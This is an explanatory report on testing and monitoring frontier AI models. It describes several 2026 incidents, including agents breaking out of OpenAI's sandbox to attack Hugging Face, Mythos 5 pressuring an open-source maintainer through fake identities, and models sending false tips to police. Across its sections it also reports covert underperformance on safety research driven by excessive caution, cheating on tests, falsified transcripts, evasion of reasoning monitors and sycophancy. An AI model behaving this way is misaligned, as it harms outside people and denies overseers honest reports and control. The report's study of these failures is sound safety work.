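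The cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra computing. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, so a three-month-old result would be about half the current figure. This calculation is rough because the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover different periods.

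AISI's remedy is to plot performance at several budgets and keep raising the budget until performance stops improving. If performance is still improving when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. Testing this way is expensive for the hardest tasks, so AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

More computing does not always improve results. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see if it succeeds.

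The right budget also depends on which attacker the evaluator is worried about, since a foreign intelligence service would spend more than a teenager. But at the average price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, which is too little to represent even a casual criminal's budget.

### Cheating

A small budget lowers a model's score, but cheating can raise it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, looked for runs in which a model broke the rules of a hacking exercise or went outside its scope. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. An AI monitor read each run, including the model's reasoning where it was available, and researchers checked the monitor against examples they had found by hand.

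Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which led AISI to suspect that training methods matter more than ability.

In one case, AISI had accidentally set an exercise that was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but in a later incident, agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

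If nobody notices the cheating, a model gets credit for a skill it may not have. GPT-5.4's detected attempts would have added at most about 14 percentage points to its success rate if they had all worked, but the monitor may have missed others. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes no successful cheating has affected those results. Cheating significantly disrupted METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

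Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Evaluators have to read long transcripts to see what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them, many with the equivalent of dozens of pages of text. It found refusals and faulty use of tools, both of which can make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in 2026), built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

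Such tools make the work faster, but they can miss things, and AISI expects them to become less effective as models find subtler ways to cheat. Zero Energy runs are also harder to review because there is no planted route, and so no intended solution to compare them with. Reviewers therefore need very clear rules about which systems and methods are off limits. AISI did run its Zero Energy tests without internet access, which at least prevented the models from looking up answers.

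### Models that recognise a test

The most recent measurements suggest that models are recognising tests more often. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. This makes it harder to measure whether a model recognises a test, because evaluators often look for signs of that in its reasoning.

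More realistic tasks can help, but the computer a test runs on may also reveal that it is a test. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

A model can recognise a test without distorting the result. A capture-the-flag exercise is obviously an exercise, but a model that tries its best will still show what it can do. The risk is that a model might hold back, which researchers call sandbagging when it is strategic. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so on their own.

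### When a model doesn't try

In August 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. The model abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary preliminary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes how OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Graders used a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

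Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points with those runs removed. It fell to 4.7 points without the runs in which Astra stated in its reasoning that it intended to withhold help secretly. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it, since removing runs can also change which kinds of task remain.

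OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that telling the model to be careful widened the performance gap by half, which fits that explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the scoring systems in that training scored secret underperformance higher than refusing or doing the whole task, though OpenAI could not establish that this caused the increase.

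The score is the same whatever the model's motive. Suppose a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model completed 15% of these items. Astra would have crossed that threshold under one description of the work and stayed below it under the other, even though its underlying ability was the same. Tests of dangerous capabilities could be especially vulnerable to this problem, because they involve tasks that a cautious model has reason to dislike.

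Low effort could explain any model's failure on a task it could have done, but not a success, so it gives no reason to doubt the Astra models' success on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is somewhat easier to accept because the model showed no gap in OpenAI's experiment, although that experiment did not involve attacking networks.

Transcript review is less useful for detecting low effort than for detecting cheating. An attack on the wrong system appears in the transcript, but a model that gives up early may look like one that couldn't do the task. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the sessions in which staff had noticed the problem, and Astra's reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less.

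Matched framings work better because evaluators can compare results without judging the model's intentions. But evaluators have to guess which difference in wording matters, and they will find nothing if the model holds back equally under both descriptions. The method also suits coding better than hacking, since stealing an administrator's password is hard to present as harmless. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which prevents filters from blocking the work but does not remove any reluctance the models learned in training.

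## Monitoring after release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a model that performs as well as it can in every test can have a fault that none of the tests cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's two accounts of the episode describe in unusual detail how the fault passed through several layers of checks.

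### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

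OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer account, acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

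The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory. Another change trained the model with an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that confirms it.

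### What the checks found

OpenAI's usual process before a launch had four main parts.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
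| Expert testing | How the model behaved in open-ended use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The update presumably passed the safety evaluations, because OpenAI normally completes them before an A/B test. But those evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse, and this model could harm people who were using it normally. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

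The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some disliked the change in the model's tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against favourable numbers and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings and then judged it by similar ratings, so the model would be expected to do well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model can exploit quirks in its human evaluators to look better without being better. A short trial also measures people's first reactions to a reply, before they know whether the advice was good.

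OpenAI could, for example, have asked the testers to identify what bothered them and then written a test for it. A short delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. This doesn't mean a company should cancel every launch that feels slightly off to someone. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

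### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates, though it had not announced this one.

OpenAI added tests, but it is less clear that poor results on them would stop a release. By November 2025, its standard pre-release tests covered emotional reliance and conversations with people showing signs of psychosis or mania. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies in 94.5% of the emotional-reliance tests, compared with 98.6% for the previous version. Its mental-health score fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. OpenAI released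 the model anyway and continued to investigate.

That may have been reasonable, because the test conversations were deliberately difficult and an early trial with real users suggested a slight improvement on mental health, though with low confidence. But the addendum does not state how large a fall would have stopped the release.

### Why release tests miss rare failures

The April update's flattery was common enough for users to notice within days. A test that measured flattery would have found it without OpenAI having to add more test prompts. Some other failures are so rare that even a test designed to detect them will usually miss them.

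Suppose a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, and a developer tests *n* independent conversations that resemble real use. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with an attacker's repeated attempts.

If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 prompts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%, of producing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the developer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 prompts, or about 30,000. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 of these failures daily.

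| Failure rate | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures per day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3 million | 10 |

Even if 1,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 30,000 failures a day on the same service.

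Measuring how often a rare failure occurs takes many more tests than finding one example of it. If a model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three failures on average. A model that failed twice as often would produce about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer would need about 100 failures, and so about a million conversations, to estimate the rate to within 20%. OpenAI had this problem in its A/B tests of GPT-5.1, where bad replies in sensitive conversations were so rare that its estimates had wide error bars. It kept measuring after launch to get more precise estimates.

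Red-teamers can find a rare failure with far fewer attempts because they look for it deliberately. But their results don't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The Decoder calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures count people who may be vulnerable, not bad replies. A fault that appears only in conversations with these users could affect thousands of people but rarely show up in a random test.

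OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. OpenAI faces lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, and a court has coordinated some of them into one proceeding in California.

### How developers monitor public use

The simplest way to measure failures after release is to have people or AI graders check a random sample of conversations. Because the sample is random, the developer can estimate how often a failure happens across the whole service. But the sample will miss most individual cases, so a developer that wants to stop them has to check every conversation automatically.

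Automatic classifiers do this, but when failures are rare, many of their alarms are false. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of failures that occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of ten million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Developers therefore need a second, more careful check before they act on an alarm.

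OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such layers. Classifiers help block harmful answers, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Another system monitors all of the public model's tool use for harmful actions the model takes on its own, which takes significant computing power. Part of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra includes a smaller amount of incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

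User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and they helped OpenAI recognise the fault in the April update. But they are less reliable for detecting sycophancy than for detecting most other faults, because the people most affected may be pleased with the replies.

Misuse investigators look at an account's behaviour over time, since a person can spread a harmful project across many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI uses a related approach for self-harm and violence, with summaries that help ChatGPT recognise danger from signals spread across conversations. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

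A developer also has to decide when a bad result should trigger a rollback. Suppose it checks 100,000 random conversations a day and normally finds ten failures. If an alarm goes off at 20 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every 290 days. If an update doubles the failure rate, the alarm has a 53% chance of going off on the first day and about a 90% chance within three days. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. OpenAI doesn't mention a numerical trigger for the April rollback in either of its accounts, and the decision seems to have depended on staff's judgement.

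Developers can turn the failures they find into regression tests, which check whether an old problem has returned. OpenAI builds some of its launch tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it tested Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. These tests help prevent repeats, but they cover only problems that somebody has already found. Scores on the conversation tests also don't estimate everyday failure rates, because the conversations are unusually difficult.

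### Predicting real use before launch

Real conversations can also help developers find problems before a launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying them with an unreleased model. Researchers take random conversations from an earlier model's public use, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After launch, the researchers run the same measurements on real traffic to check their predictions.

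*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half after a launch, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, for example 15 in 100,000 when the true rate was 10.

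GPT-5.2 also classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), whereas it classified nearly all examples from traditional evaluations as tests. This realism is a considerable advantage now that models identify tests more often.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better mainly where rates had changed, which is where a developer most needs a prediction. The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real results, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

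The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but tells the user it was searching. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. The simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million.

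A simulation of the April 2025 update would probably have contained plenty of flattery, but OpenAI would still have needed a grader that recognised flattery as a fault, or a person who noticed it.

Developers have since applied the idea to agents, starting with their own staff's work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

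### Privacy and open-weight models

Monitoring requires someone or something to read people's conversations. For the simulation study, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information automatically. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. These limits protect privacy, but they mean the predictions may not apply to the excluded users, who could behave differently.

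Outside researchers have even less data. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with participants' consent. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but WildChat contains little of the tool use that makes newer agents risky.

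A developer that publishes its model's weights can monitor only the copies it runs itself. If an open-weight model had the same fault as the April update, its developer could publish a corrected version but could not count the people still using the faulty one.

### NIST's review of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for CAISI, describes these and other difficulties. NIST published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants, and divides monitoring into six categories.

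| Category | Main question | Example of an unsolved difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Developers often lack reliable correct answers for comparison |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Developers know little about users' intentions or how using the system changes them |
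| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations don't track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm may be spread too thinly for any one person to notice |

Sycophancy belongs mainly under human factors, the category where Rao and colleagues found the widest range of problems. Human factors came up more often among workshop participants than in the research literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so surveys would be a poor way to detect flattery.

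Other difficulties affect every category. No widely trusted standards exist for what to measure or how far a system can depart from its normal behaviour before someone must act. Companies have little incentive to share information that could expose them to lawsuits or help competitors. Monitoring also costs money, and participants said it was hard to hire qualified people. They disagreed or were unsure about questions such as who should monitor a system, how often, and who must fix any problems.

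The document records what practitioners and researchers consider difficult but does not measure how common each problem is. A workshop participant's complaint may describe only one company. Still, the lack of agreement on who should act is a serious gap for products such as HubSpot's Breeze agents, where several companies share responsibility.

### Why incident counts are not a rate of harm

When developers don't share their monitoring results, outsiders often rely on databases of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

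Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which improves the quality of the records but limits how many they can add. Its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases, and its past totals can change because it also adds cases from previous years. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, automatically searches news in several languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The two totals differ so much because the two sources use different methods and definitions. Both depend heavily on journalists, so greater public interest in AI could raise the counts even if harm stayed the same.

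Calculating a rate also requires knowing how much people used AI. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 60%, from about 500 million in April 2025 to 800 million by October. Many incidents involve other products, but this growth shows how incidents could rise even if each use became safer. Incidents also vary enormously in size, yet a database could count a faulty update to ChatGPT as one incident, the same as a scam with a single victim.

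A survey by the AI Index and McKinsey produced different results from the databases. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Unlike the databases, the survey does not depend on news coverage, though organisations may not notice or admit every incident, and the survey did not include China.

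The databases probably miss most of the harm from faults like sycophancy. Someone who makes a bad decision after a chatbot encourages it may never blame the chatbot, and a journalist is unlikely to hear about it. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents may fill some of the gap, but only for harms the developers detect.

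## Tests that caused harm: the breaches of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations or people during tests of how well models could hack. All three had removed safeguards that might have hidden the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet for a different reason in each case.

| Tester | When the agents acted | When the tester found out | Internet access |
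|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–19 July, with earlier signs from May | 19–20 July | Blocked, but the agents broke out |
| Anthropic | From January | 24 July, and August for a fourth case | Open by mistake |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Open on purpose |

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release.

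The models had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. They had no direct internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's research systems and used them to get online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

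Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A few recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

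OpenAI's first account described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues (two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already knew how to produce the flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject the flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so attacking another company did not raise the agents' scores.

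OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

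OpenAI used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert is also of little use if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did after the alarm on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run.

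Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's review of its old tests

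OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three breaches, the earliest from April.

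All three breaches happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model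 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how the models behave when they can reach real targets. Anthropic does not report how many of the runs had a working connection. If few did, the rate among those runs could be far higher.

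The first review also missed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which disclosed it in September, had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four cases. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four breaches and nothing else as serious.

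Reviews like this depend on accurate records, but in the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, making it look as if the agents had run a different command. The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. But the false records could still mislead an investigator.

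The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the four breaches were a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one contractor, Irregular, built all the tests. That explains how the models got online but not why they behaved as they did there, and Mythos 5 soon did something similar in a test that Irregular had not built.

### The UK institute's test with open internet

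UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two of its cyber ranges. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

In the most serious breach, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left messages inviting other agents to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says the margin between failure and success was narrow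 in several cases.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity, and some agents built on the work of others, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often either model would take such actions independently.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. As was common practice, the institute had given the models internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI acknowledges that it once judged the risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also seen no need to tell the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where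 they had everything they needed.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agents had been active since 25 July. By then OpenAI had announced its own breach, and Anthropic had suspended its cyber evaluations.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". The name fits AISI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task.

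### Mistaken or making excuses

In its July report, Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' conduct. The models had been instructed to attack something and told that nothing around them was real, which they could reasonably have believed.

The company withdrew part of that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them carry on, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It also concedes that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

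The main evidence comes from replaying the Mythos 5 run from different points and editing what the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the signs that the internet was real were unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

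In the most encouraging part of the July report, Anthropic noted that its newest model was the one that stopped by itself. Researchers also reran that model from earlier points, and it continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped by luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

On 23 October, AISI published its own inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026). The institute stresses that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm however a model behaves, but that the behaviour still needs explaining because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often attacked even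 in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5's faulty justifications always favoured the view that the targets were simulated. An honest but confused model would presumably make mistakes in both directions, so this supports the idea that the model was reasoning towards the answer it needed.

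Anthropic's parallel analysis suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually likely to attack the open-source project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

The targets in these experiments really were simulated, so a model that said so was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the models' justifications for this conclusion were still invalid. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, since a model could otherwise excuse almost anything it did in a test.

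False reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

### Harm before any release decision

Developers run cyber evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, but in these cases the harm came before any release. OpenAI had no plans to launch its prototype, so a final check before launch would never have covered it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without knowing that an early version had broken into outsiders' systems, and it took about seven months to find out.

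Anthropic already had the evidence in its records, but nobody had checked the transcripts of the capability runs carefully enough to see how the model behaved while earning its scores. Anthropic's separate tests of its models' conduct did not reveal the problem either. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one.

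Delays also affected organisations beyond these three. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents affected an outside party. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Mitiga sells protection against such agents, so its executive has an interest in stressing the danger, but the delays suggest that the lapses disclosed in July were not isolated.

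Testers therefore need to contain and monitor a model before they know how dangerous it is, even though the test is meant to show how much containment the model needs. It is safest to assume that a new model may be considerably more capable than the last one, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

### Realistic tests and contained ones

Testers have good reasons to make tests realistic. Criminals have internet access, so testing a model without it may understate what they could do with the model. Realistic targets also make it harder for a model to distinguish a test from real use.

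But a lifelike exercise gives a model less reason to stop when it reaches a real company. Anthropic pointed out in July that practice targets often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the exercise is over. Telling the model that everything is simulated makes the problem worse if that is false.

Clear instructions are the easiest remedy. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope. The replays of Opus 4.7 support this, but those of Mythos 5 show that some models will attack even when told that the target is a real outsider. Instructions can reduce the number of incidents, but testers can't rely on them for containment.

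A tester could also leave some safeguards on. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But the test then measures the protected product, so testers would learn less about what someone could do with stolen weights or with a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards.

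A closed replica such as Zero Energy is the most secure option, but Zero Energy was slow to build and still differed from a real company's network. Closing the network is also not enough by itself. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and wrongly believed it was secure.

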